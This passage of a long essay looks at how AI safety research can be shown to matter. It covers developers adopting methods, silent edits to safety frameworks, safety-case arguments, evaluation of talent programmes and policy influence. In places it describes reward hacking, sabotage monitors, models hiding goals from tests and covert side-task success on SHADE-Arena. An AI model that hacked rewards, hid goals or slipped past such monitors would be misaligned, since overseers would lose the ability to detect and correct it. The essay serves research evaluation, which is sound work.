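|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer publishes a test of the method in its own reinforcement learning | 31 March 2026 | Met in November 2025 |
| A frontier developer reports that it trained a released model with the method | 30 June 2026 | Met in February 2026 |
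| The same developer reports using it for a more capable model | 31 December 2026 | Met in April 2026, depending on the meaning of "released" |
| The developer credits our paper for the method | 31 December 2026 | Arguable for Wichers and colleagues; not met by these reports for Tan and colleagues |
| A developer with no author on either paper reports training a released model with it | 31 December 2026 | Open until the deadline |

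Two of these signs, release and credit, need precise wording. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small set of customers, so it counts as released if "released" includes limited access but not if it means available to the public. In its February report, Anthropic attributes the method to its own work on emergent misalignment, but the same page also links to the post by Wichers and colleagues. A reader could treat that link as credit or as a mere convenience, so the entry should specify whether such a link counts.

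The first three signs would have been poor evidence of Tan and colleagues' influence even if the group had registered them. Anthropic's staff were also developing the method, so these signs were likely to appear whether or not anyone there read the group's paper. Use by a second developer would be more informative, but that developer's researchers might have learned the idea from Anthropic. Tan and colleagues would therefore need the second developer to credit their paper or recognisably use their code or datasets.

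Indicators for the work by Wichers and colleagues could show that a fellowship programme inside a company produced something the company used, but they would be weak evidence about whether an outside group with an equally good paper could expect the same. A funder estimating base rates should treat internal and external projects separately.

### Use and rejection behind closed doors

Developers can hide most adoption more easily than they can publish it. Anthropic removes text from the public versions of its risk reports if the text could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercially sensitive information. In the Mythos Preview report, footnotes mark cuts for "intellectual property protection" in the sections on training tasks and on keeping evaluations out of training. A developer that found a better training method might well treat it as intellectual property, especially if it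 also made the model more useful.

Developers may also keep some models internal. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. If Anthropic had used an outside group's method on Model 2, an indicator that counted only mentions in released models' system cards would have missed it. The group could instead count mentions in any public document about any model the developer runs, but it should decide this before the work starts.

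Rejection leaves even less evidence. A developer may test a method, find that it makes the model worse at programming, and decide not to use it. Outsiders can't distinguish this from the developer never having heard of the method, so the research team can't tell whether to improve the method, make it cheaper, or write to a different person. The team can ask the developer and keep a dated record of the replies, but other people usually can't check what staff said in private.

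Developers occasionally explain why they have not acted. Anthropic writes that it deliberately left some undesirable behaviours alone, such as whistleblowing by the model, because it had not studied their causes closely enough to choose a principled fix. A researcher proposing a fix for whistleblowing therefore knows that Anthropic wants an explanation of the cause, and could register that explanation as an earlier step.

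### When commitments change without notice

A team may also hope that its work will appear in a frontier safety framework, a general name for responsible scaling policies and similar documents. One indicator could be a developer's commitment to run a particular evaluation. But developers revise these documents, and their summaries of the changes can omit the commitment the team cares about.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and the accompanying announcements and changelogs. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu matched the commitments in the older and newer texts, which gave 710 entries to compare.

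Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If the account mentioned only the general type of commitment, Zhu counted the change as partially announced.

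Developers had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs. These contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its type, without the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify it at all | 118 | 30% |

The share of silent changes is 30%, or 64% if partial announcements also count as silent. The remaining four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

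Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them somewhere less binding. On the strict definition, developers were silent about 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not claim that developers meant to hide anything. The staff who write a changelog may focus on what they have added because they are proudest of it.

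Some of the unannounced changes affect commitments that an indicator might depend on. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. An outside group that tests models could have registered the original commitment as its indicator and continued to believe it was in force.

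The 30% figure is more secure than the 64%. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from Claude models. Anthropic, one of the developers under study, makes these models. Two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty entries. They agreed well with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it, partially announced it or left it out fell below the usual threshold even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were between announced and partially announced, which affects only the 64% figure. Splitting a document into many small commitments also makes unannounced changes look more common. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the rates fell from 64% to 49% and from 30% to 20%. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it isn't clear whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing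 changes.

An outsider should therefore compare the two texts directly and keep a copy of the original. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets anyone confirm later that the saved copy is the one the entry referred to. Setting check dates is part of deciding how to handle an indicator that a rewrite has removed.

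A good changelog can be very short. The one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that on 10 February the company changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in one sentence, to match an earlier commitment. The entry shows readers exactly where the added word narrowed the text.

### What California and the EU require

Two sets of rules now make framework texts a more dependable source. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework since 1 January 2026. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the framework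 changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

This helps a team choose when to check its indicators. If an indicator is a new commitment from a large developer covered by SB 53, the team can check the text thirty days after a revision instead of waiting for someone to notice the change. The European duty to report to the AI Office is less useful to outsiders unless the company also publishes what it sends.

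Neither rule guarantees that readers will learn which promises changed. A developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing each change, and Zhu proposes requiring such a list by law. On the strict definition, 60% of changes were silent in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to show an effect of the law in either direction.

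These duties to revise the framework don't require a company to name the research behind its training methods. They can help a team verify the prediction "a developer will commit to testing for sabotage", but the team still depends on system cards and risk reports to verify "a developer will train its model with our method".

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose the developer in the monitor example claims that its coding agent is very unlikely to sabotage its software unnoticed. As evidence, it reports that the monitor caught 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that staff had planted. The developer then has to explain why this result supports the claim. It might argue that the planted acts resemble what a misaligned agent would try, that the agent can't tell when it is being tested, and that someone responds to each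 alarm before the code goes into use. If any of these assumptions is false, the result may provide very little support for the claim.

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares how safety engineers and AI researchers use them. It points to a published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported only by evidence, with no argument linking the two.

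They also object that AI safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. In their view, many AI safety cases rely too much on the equivalent of test flights. Without proper risk management, a safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made.

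They mostly criticise research on how to write safety cases, such as sketches and templates, and they accept that its methods of evaluation are rigorous. But their warning also applies to indicators. A company could write a safety case as a formality and fill it with references to alignment papers, and the researchers could each say that a safety case had cited their work. To learn whether the safety case relies on a piece of research, an outsider can ask whether the argument would fail without it.

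### The removal test

The test starts with the claim and the developer's confidence in it. The outsider crosses out every passage where the research supports the claim, along with anything that depends on those passages, and reads what remains. The main claim may then fail, a supporting claim may weaken, or nothing may change. A team should say in its entry which of these results would count as success.

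The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 is a good document to try it on. Anthropic concludes that the risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible. Its argument about the model's goals has three main claims:

- models trained by Anthropic's current methods are fairly unlikely to develop dangerous goals that they pursue consistently;
- the company's tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals;
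- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

Anthropic says that none of these claims is sufficient alone. It also claims that the model has limited ability to plan and reason in secret, which supports Anthropic's confidence in monitoring and security.

Inoculation prompting supports the claim about training. Anthropic thinks dangerous goals would most likely come from reward hacking that spreads into other behaviour, and it lists inoculation prompting as one of many measures against this. If an outsider removes it from the report, the claim about training becomes a little weaker, but the conclusion almost certainly still holds. The report still describes tools that help researchers find tasks whose instructions and rewards don't match. It also still includes the finding that behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier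 models, except for some over-eager behaviour when Opus 4.6 operated a computer's graphical interface. The experience with earlier models and the tests of Opus 4.6 also remain as evidence.

The test is easier to apply to the Mythos Preview report because Anthropic ranks its evidence about training in rough order of importance. It puts the monitoring of training data first, together with checks on training tasks and inoculation prompting as additional protections. Without inoculation prompting, Anthropic would have less reason for confidence about bad behaviour that the checks and the monitor had missed, and it might have to describe the protection from its training process as slightly less than "moderately strong". But other evidence again supports the larger argument.

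So a method can reach lasting use and still contribute little to a safety case. The unnamed datasets from earlier papers are only a small part of the Mythos Preview report, but Anthropic uses them in a check of its monitor. It concludes from this check that the monitor gives strong, though imperfect, visibility into reward hacks and data known to cause emergent misalignment. If an outsider removes the datasets from the argument, the check no longer supports the part about emergent misalignment. Monitoring is also in the group of evidence that Anthropic ranks first. By this test, the datasets arguably matter more to the argument than inoculation prompting does, although a search for adoption would probably miss them.

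### Where the removal test goes wrong

Removing one piece of evidence at a time can underestimate research that has a substitute. For example, Anthropic's main tests of whether Mythos Preview can take forbidden actions without being noticed include SHADE-Arena, in which a model attempts a secret side task, and a similar private test called Minimal-LinuxBench. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when reasoning at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. If an outsider removes either test, the other still supports the claim that the model is bad at hiding such actions. Removing both would weaken that claim much more, so an outsider should also try removing groups of similar evidence.

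The removal test can also underestimate research that changes the model. Deleting the sentence about inoculation prompting doesn't change the results of Anthropic's tests, but those results came from a model trained with the method. Without inoculation prompting, the model might have behaved worse and the tests might have found something alarming. The removal test measures how much the written argument depends on the research, so estimating how the model would have behaved without the research requires other evidence.

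Finally, an argument may depend on a piece of research even when no decision depends on the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed, as practice for possible future duties. Anthropic (2025) states that the pilot was not "load-bearing" under its own policy, because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. A method could therefore have been essential to the report without affecting any release.

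The same question arises for later reports. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. This fits the complaint that justification comes after the decision. But the report also covers development, including checks on tasks before training and monitoring during training. In it, Anthropic discloses an error that gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic would have had little reason to include this if it only wanted to justify a decision it had already made.

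According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to low in its August 2026 report, from very low in February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi, lists several training problems that the company disclosed, such as training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The conclusions of such reports can change, so it is useful to ask which research would change them.

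Outside reviews offer a partial check on the removal test, since the author of a method is a poor judge of how essential it is. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, in which Anthropic considers eight ways that sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and names the factors that make each one less likely. A team could register as an indicator that an independent reviewer names its method as an important factor. It should also specify which version of the report it means, because METR reviewed drafts from February and March and expected the public report to change to match the later one.

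### When hardly any cases are public

Anthropic published at least five such documents between October 2025 and August 2026: the pilot, the reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a broader risk report in February that also covered other models, and a report on the situation in August. These are closer to full safety cases than the sketches in the research literature, but they come from one company and repeat many of the same arguments. A method that appears in three of them is therefore evidence of adoption by one developer, not three.

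For the safety case indicator, this makes silence almost worthless. Suppose that a route works if some developer's safety case depends on a team's research, and that the team gives this a probability of 10%. Suppose also that outsiders would be able to see this dependence in only 20% of such cases, and would never see it by mistake. If no sign appears, the probability falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%.

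If outsiders could see the dependence in 80% of cases, the same lack of public evidence would lower the probability to about 2.2%. Both visibility figures are invented, but comparing the results shows how much the indicator depends on what developers publish.

A team can use a conditional forecast to separate whether a developer will publish a risk report from whether that report will depend on the team's method. It might write: "If a frontier developer other than Anthropic publishes a full risk report by 31 December 2027, the named reviewer will find that removing our method weakens one of its main claims. We put the probability at 10%." If no such report appears, the forecast is void rather than false. The team should also register how likely it thinks such a report is, because a funder can judge little from a forecast that will probably never apply.

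## Indicators for talent development

Talent routes are easier to check than adoption, because most of a developer's staff list their employer on a public profile, while the developer can keep its training methods secret. In the monitor example, anyone can find out in 2028 whether the student who wrote half the code has joined a developer's safety team. It is much harder to find out how much the project contributed to that move.

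### Three claims behind one placement

A project that reports a trainee's new job in AI safety may be making any of these claims:

- *Skill:* the trainee can do something useful that they could not do before.
- *Entry:* the trainee works in AI safety because of the project, and would otherwise have gone elsewhere or arrived later.
- *Net gain:* the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able.

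A student can learn from a project without getting a job in the field because of it, and either can happen without the field gaining. A student who already has a job offer from an AI developer may learn a lot from the project but would have entered the field anyway. Another may learn little and get a job because of the supervisor's reference. A biologist who had never considered AI safety may learn a lot, apply for a post, and be chosen over an equally good candidate. The field then gains only if the other candidate finds something useful to do elsewhere in it.

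| Claim | A suitable indicator | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The trainee does a set task better after the project than before, according to a marker who does not know which attempt is which | The trainee's or supervisor's impression of progress |
| Entry | On a fixed date, more trainees than narrowly rejected applicants work in the field | The share of trainees who work in the field |
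| Net gain | The employer reports, when hiring, that the next candidate was clearly weaker or that the post would have stayed empty | The fact that the trainee got the job |

Programmes rarely look for evidence of net gain, because it has to come from employers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours comes close to providing it by noting that, in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. But this doesn't show how good the employer's next choice was.

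The claim also depends on what the field is short of. MATS Research, which runs a large research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, which makes organisations very selective about juniors. If the number of supervisors limits the number of junior posts, one more good junior mostly changes who gets a post. A trainee who needs little supervision, or who can soon supervise others, would add more. MATS Research's report on the interviews summarises impressions and gives no figures, so a team can use it to decide which skills to name but not to calculate a net gain.

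The same interviewees gave more weight to a reference from a trusted researcher who had worked with the candidate than to interviews or publications. A project that leads to such a reference can therefore help an employer choose well, even if the trainee learned nothing and would have found a job anyway. A team that expects this benefit should register it separately, for example by asking employers whether they would have interviewed the trainee without the reference.

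### What 17 programmes published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the published results of 17 talent programmes. The auditor used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the programme's own page.

| What the programme had done | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran | 0 of 17 |
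| Published a response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 of 17 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| Published caveats about method beside its headline figure | 2 of 17 |

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It didn't define "impactful roles" or say how many graduates the figure was based on. Most of the programmes are small and short, and the auditor accepted that their staff have little time or training for evaluation. But nearly all of them score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have what they need to use rejected applicants as a comparison group.

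AI Safety Camp was the only one of these programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field, so participants who seem to have progressed a lot may not have needed the camp. The assessment still had close ties to the camp. Holton and Yagudin worked for Arb Research, whose two directors had attended it, and both the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft.

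ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, published its own assessment in response to the audit. It chose its outcome measures after running its cohorts but before surveying alumni. By then, staff usually have some idea of how their alumni are doing and can unintentionally choose measures that favour their programme.

MATS replied that its main aim is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. It picks the strongest applicants and assumes that anyone with a better option would take it. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks the realistic alternative is for junior researchers to find funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails.

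The auditor answered that a programme can measure speed, because the date of someone's first job in the field is usually public. The programme could compare how long admitted and narrowly rejected applicants took to find that job. So the reply changes which outcome MATS should measure, but MATS still needs a comparison.

MATS also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Such a funder might do this better than an outside evaluator, because judging which research reduces risk takes specialist knowledge. Critics answered that choosing between grants is different from measuring a programme's effects, and that other funders and applicants can't check a private report. MATS agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, but expected it to be hard to hire. Until the reports are published,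 outsiders can see only that the funder kept funding MATS, which is weak evidence of what the reports contain.

A commenter suggested that MATS use a lottery to choose among its best applicants for one round. MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants did next, which requires no change to admissions.

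### What the MATS figures count

MATS publishes more than most programmes, so outsiders can check what its percentages mean. In 2024 it surveyed its alumni and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. At that rate, if 80% of respondents worked on AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many of the people who did not reply also did.

In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure presumably excludes alumni who had published nothing. It also combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks there was a one in ten chance that they needed MATS can truthfully answer "possibly". Fewer said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%).

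About 30% of the MATS alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend, compared with 35% in an earlier survey that MATS used to set its stipend. The auditor suspected that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring its selection of participants more than its effect on them. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives other reasons for these answers. Some alumni had savings or a job to return to, and all of them already knew how useful the programme had been to them.

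In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 106 of the 123 replies and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
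| Other | 6 |

According to the analysis, connections and credentials dominate, although skill is the most common single answer. Both readings are defensible, because the résumé, connections and reference together received 75 mentions. The difference matters for net gain because a better résumé can help someone get a job without making them better at it.

The employment figures from this survey are harder to use. According to the text, 50 to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the table puts the share at 83 to 100%. Another column, headed "frontier lab", ranges from 50 to 100%. In one cohort of 18 people, the table lists 100% under "frontier lab" and 94% as working at an AI safety organisation. The two columns can't both show where people mainly work, so neither is suitable as a placement rate.

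Publication counts come from a tracker instead of a survey, but they are hard to compare across cohorts. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists at least one publication for 26 of 42 people (62%) in cohort 6.0, 31 of 33 (94%) in cohort 6.1 and 12 of 87 (14%) in cohort 9.0. Cohort 9.0 had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6. Cohort numbers ending in .1 refer to the extension phase, which gives some scholars several more months of research. People who took part in both phases count only towards the later one. At least in 2024, scholars needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan to enter the extension, so the higher rate in cohort 6.1 partly reflects who was admitted.

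MATS's report on its spring 2024 extension comes closest to checking a prediction. Near the end of the extension, 16 of the 36 scholars recorded their career plans, and about five months later 18 scholars described what they were doing. MATS says most scholars had aimed to join a frontier developer, but it found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to do so and did. Several had tried. One scholar did join a frontier developer, in a technical job outside safety.

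This is useful because the scholars recorded their plans beforehand, but the sample is tiny. Anyone who got such a job straight after the main programme also had no reason to enter the extension, and hiring may have changed since 2024. Still, a team registering the prediction "our trainee will join a frontier developer's safety team within a year" should have a good reason to give it a high probability.

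A few months earlier, mentors had assessed 56 scholars from the same year's main programme and judged that 41% "could" receive a job offer from a developer's safety team. The later result does not contradict them, because a forecast that someone "could" receive an offer is almost impossible to refute. If the mentors had given each scholar a probability of receiving an offer by a certain date, MATS could have measured how accurate their forecasts were.

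The extension report also shows how much the definition of success matters. Of the 18 respondents, 11 (61%) worked full-time on AI safety and six were doing independent research, which some alumni did while looking for a permanent job. The summary puts 6% at technical safety organisations, but a later passage puts about 17% at "established orgs". According to the summary, 75% of scholars published something, and 57% of these, or 43% of the cohort, had work accepted by a conference. Later, the report applies the 57% to the whole cohort. A register entry should therefore state who is included in the denominator, and whether independent research or another fellowship counts as a placement. Further fellowships are not rare, since 11% of the 647 people in one dataset on nine fellowships did another one afterwards.

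### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who barely qualified for admission with those who just missed it. For example, if a programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with at least 70, the method compares those who scored 70 or slightly more with those who scored slightly less.

1. Before looking anyone up, the evaluators fix the outcome and the date, say full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
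2. One person copies the job each applicant held on that date. Another, who sees only the job, decides whether it counts. This prevents the judge from noticing the fellowship on someone's profile.
3. The evaluators plot success against application score. They fit one line to the applicants just below 70 and another to those just above.
4. They extend both lines to 70. If the upper line reaches 60% there and the lower line 45%, the estimated effect of admission is 15 percentage points.

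Comparing all admitted applicants with all rejected ones might show success rates of 75% and 20%. Most of that 55-point gap could exist without the programme, because stronger applicants tend to do better anyway. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff of 70 have nearly the same score and differ mainly in whether they were admitted. The evaluators should also check that nothing else changes abruptly at 70. If applicants just above it had many more earlier publications, or if unusually many people scored exactly 70, staff may have raised the scores of their favourites.

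This version is called sharp because the score alone decides who takes part. In a fuzzy design, some admitted applicants decline and a few below the line get in. If crossing the line raises the chance of taking part by 70 percentage points and the chance of success by 10.5 points, the effect of taking part is 10.5 / 0.7 = 15 points.

Regression discontinuity needs a real score cutoff for funding, and there isn't one if staff often ignore the scores. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, which studied fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Staff also considered their institutes' research priorities, and decided about one application in eight out of score order. Jacob and Lefgren had earlier used regression discontinuity on NIH fellowships and found that they raised publications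 by 20% over five years, but Heggeness and colleagues considered the method invalid for the fellowships they studied.

One study matched funded with unfunded fellowship applicants in a sample of 14,276 people, using review scores in some versions of the analysis and personal background in others. A fellowship raised the probability of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning the type of grant that marks an independent career by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

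Matching gives the right answer only if the data include everything that affected both selection and success. Heggeness and colleagues argue that NIH staff, like the researchers, could not see the differences between applicants that remained after matching. This argument is not fully convincing, because staff read whole applications. Reassuringly, the fellowship had no significant "effect" on facts settled before the award, such as the field of an applicant's degree. Even if the estimate is right, it is evidence of entry and perhaps of skill, but not of a net gain. NIH has a limited budget, so a former fellow who wins a grant may take it from another scientist who would have used it equally well.

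Detecting effects of this size takes a large sample. If half of the rejected applicants succeed, a simple comparison needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and about 93 for a 20-point improvement. With 30 people in each group, the programme would have to raise the success rate from 50% to about 84% for the same chance of detection. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it must also estimate the two slopes. The NIH sample was large enough, as was the sample of 3,678 people in *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino, 2021), which compared winners of a US graduate fellowship with applicants who received an honourable mention but no money. The fellowship raised the share who completed a PhD by 2.5 points and the share in academic research jobs by 4.3 points.

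MATS could try something similar. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, of whom about 120 received offers and 63 were put on a waiting list. Each group of mentors ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cutoff. But a simple comparison of people who received offers with those on the waiting list could detect a difference of about 21 percentage points, or about 10 if five such cohorts were combined.

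The two groups are probably quite similar. Among people who got in, applications only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. According to the analysis, they explained at most about 25% of the variation, though its results for individual cohorts range from 8% to 34%. Kidd also says that many rejected applicants are very proficient. Some of them apply again and get in, so the evaluators would have to decide beforehand whether to classify each person by the first decision on their application. They would also need a legal basis for using the scores, which applicants supplied for another purpose.

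A member of ML4Good's staff raised a more basic objection, saying that they run the programme mainly for its best three participants, who may have more impact than the other twelve combined, and that no near-miss applicants are comparable to these three. When another commenter raised a similar point, the auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither the commenters nor the auditor offered data. A funder can use a near-miss study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to determine whether the programme is worthwhile for its best participants.

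### A project with three juniors

Most research projects train too few people for their success rate to be strong evidence that the training helped. Suppose the monitor group takes on three juniors, and that 60% of people like them end up in AI safety anyway. Without the project's help, all three would do so 22% of the time. If the project raised each one's chance to 75%, all three would do so 42% of the time. Seeing all three enter the field would therefore give a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The group can learn more by registering specific predictions about each person.

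Measuring talent development can start with one skill, defined narrowly enough to test. Employers told MATS Research that they want research taste, meaning good judgment about which questions to pursue, but there is no agreed test for it. The ability to design a set of planted sabotage that exposes a monitor's blind spots is easier to check. One junior researcher could do this for codebase A before the project and codebase B afterwards, while another does them in reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the codebases isn't mistaken for progress. An outside researcher would then grade the attempts without knowing when each was written, much as MATS has had alumni grade research plans.

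Such a test is better than asking the people involved. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 programme rated their gains at 1.5 points out of 10 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste, but it is unclear how much of this was politeness or pride. Mentors' ratings have a different weakness. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but *MATS fellow selection* found that 60 to 70% of the variation in their ratings reflected a single overall impression.

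The group can also register a forecast of independent output, for example: "By 30 June 2028 this junior will publish a paper or tool on overseeing AI agents, as lead author and with no co-author from our group. Probability: 35%." The forecast excludes co-authors from the group because a paper written with the supervisor may mainly reflect the supervisor's ability. Some employers told MATS Research that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

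The best available evidence on entry is the junior's own plan, recorded before the project starts. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, for example, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. The answers included alignment research without a mentor (24%) and with one (13%), so up to 37% expected to be doing such research anyway. Another 21% expected to be working at a technology company outside alignment.

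These plans can be wrong. One scholar said they would probably have taken a job at an AI developer, but added that this might not have been realistic. The group should therefore ask each junior which offers they already have, and how likely they think they are to be working on AI safety on a given date without the project. It should ask after offering the place, because applicants may exaggerate their commitment to get in. If the three juniors answer 70%, 40% and 10%, then by their own estimates an average of 1.2 of them would enter the field without the project. If all three do enter, the group can credit the project with at most 1.8 entries.

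The group can ask the runner-up for each place the same questions, if they agree, and check on them on the same date. Two or three runners-up are too few to estimate an effect, but if all of them are working in AI safety by then, the group should hesitate to claim that its own juniors needed the project.

When a junior gets a job, the supervisor can ask the employer what they would have done if this person had not applied. The entry should include the exact wording of the question, because an employer who is asked "Was she your best candidate?" will almost always say yes. Some employers will refuse to answer, and the group should record those refusals too.

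Publishing a 35% forecast about a named junior could embarrass them or harm their job search. The group can instead publish only a hash of the entry and reveal the text later if the junior agrees. It should also record how it chose its juniors, because the easiest way to get three placements out of three is to pick people who already have job offers. The plans recorded at the start would reveal this.

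## Indicators for policy influence

Governments publish more about their decisions than developers or employers do. An outsider can read a bill, its amendments and the resulting law. But these documents rarely explain why officials chose one wording over another, and research can affect that choice in several ways.

### Three ways officials use research

Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, distinguished seven meanings of "use" in 1979. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises them. Later researchers often work with three. In *instrumental* use, research changes a decision. In *conceptual* use, it changes how officials see a problem. In *symbolic* use, officials cite research to support a decision they have already made, or commission it to deflect criticism. The imaginary monitoring group could encounter all three kinds of use.

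| Use | What happens | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | An official who planned to require only tests before release reads the paper and adds a duty to monitor agents in use | The duty appears between two drafts, ideally with a memo that gives the paper as the reason |
| Conceptual | Officials begin to ask who watches an agent after its release | New questions and terms in speeches and consultations, often with no citation |
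| Symbolic | A ministry decides to require monitoring after an accident, then looks for a paper to put in the footnote | A citation beside a duty that earlier drafts already contained |

The final document could contain the same footnote in all three cases, so a citation alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Comparing drafts helps, because a duty that appeared in the drafts before the citation did probably has another origin. This isn't conclusive, since the official may have read the paper before writing the first draft.

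Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* and found that all three kinds of use matter at the same time. Weiss thought a single study seldom changes a decision, and that when one does, the decision is usually narrow. In her view, social research influences policy mostly through ideas that gradually spread among informed people, partly because social science rarely produces a technology that others can copy. Alignment research may be somewhat different, because a regulator could copy a test for sabotage directly.

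How research is likely to be used also depends on the audience. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a seminar with Weiss, records her finding that members of the US Congress most often used research to support positions they already held. Conceptual use was more common in government agencies. Members of Congress also read very little and relied on conversation, which leaves no public record.

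Weiss's study of DARE shows how slow and ambiguous conceptual use can be. In this US programme, police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that the children were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but school districts kept the programme, partly because they liked pupils and police getting to know each other. About eight years after the first evaluations, Weiss's team interviewed decision-makers in 16 districts, many of which were by then cutting back or ending DARE. Teenage drug use had also stopped looking like a crisis, so the evaluations weren't the only reason.

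A register entry is badly suited to this kind of influence, because conceptual use may "leave few signs of its passage" (Davies and Nutley, 2008, *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*). Davies and Nutley warn researchers against concentrating on instrumental use just because it is easier to identify. The monitoring group could register a prediction that officials will ask a new question, for example that a government consultation will ask how developers monitor their agents after release. This would be weak evidence of influence, because many other people could have prompted the question.

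### Signs from first contact to a law in force

| Sign | Public record to search | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An official asks the group for a briefing | Committee witness lists and, where governments publish them, registers of meetings | The official is asking everyone, or wants to be seen consulting experts |
| A government quotes the group's consultation response | The government's published reply to the consultation | It quotes the response as one view among many, or in order to reject it |
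| An official report cites the research | The report's references, or a database of policy documents | The citation is background, or supports a decision already made |
| A draft contains the group's wording or threshold | Successive versions of the bill, code or guidance | Several groups proposed the same thing, or all copied an older text |
| A duty comes into force | The published law and its start date | The duty has the right name but requires much less than the group proposed |

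Research doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. Davies and Nutley criticise similar lists for implying that each stage leads to the next and that all steps are equally hard. An official can copy a definition into a draft without citing its source or speaking to the people who wrote it.

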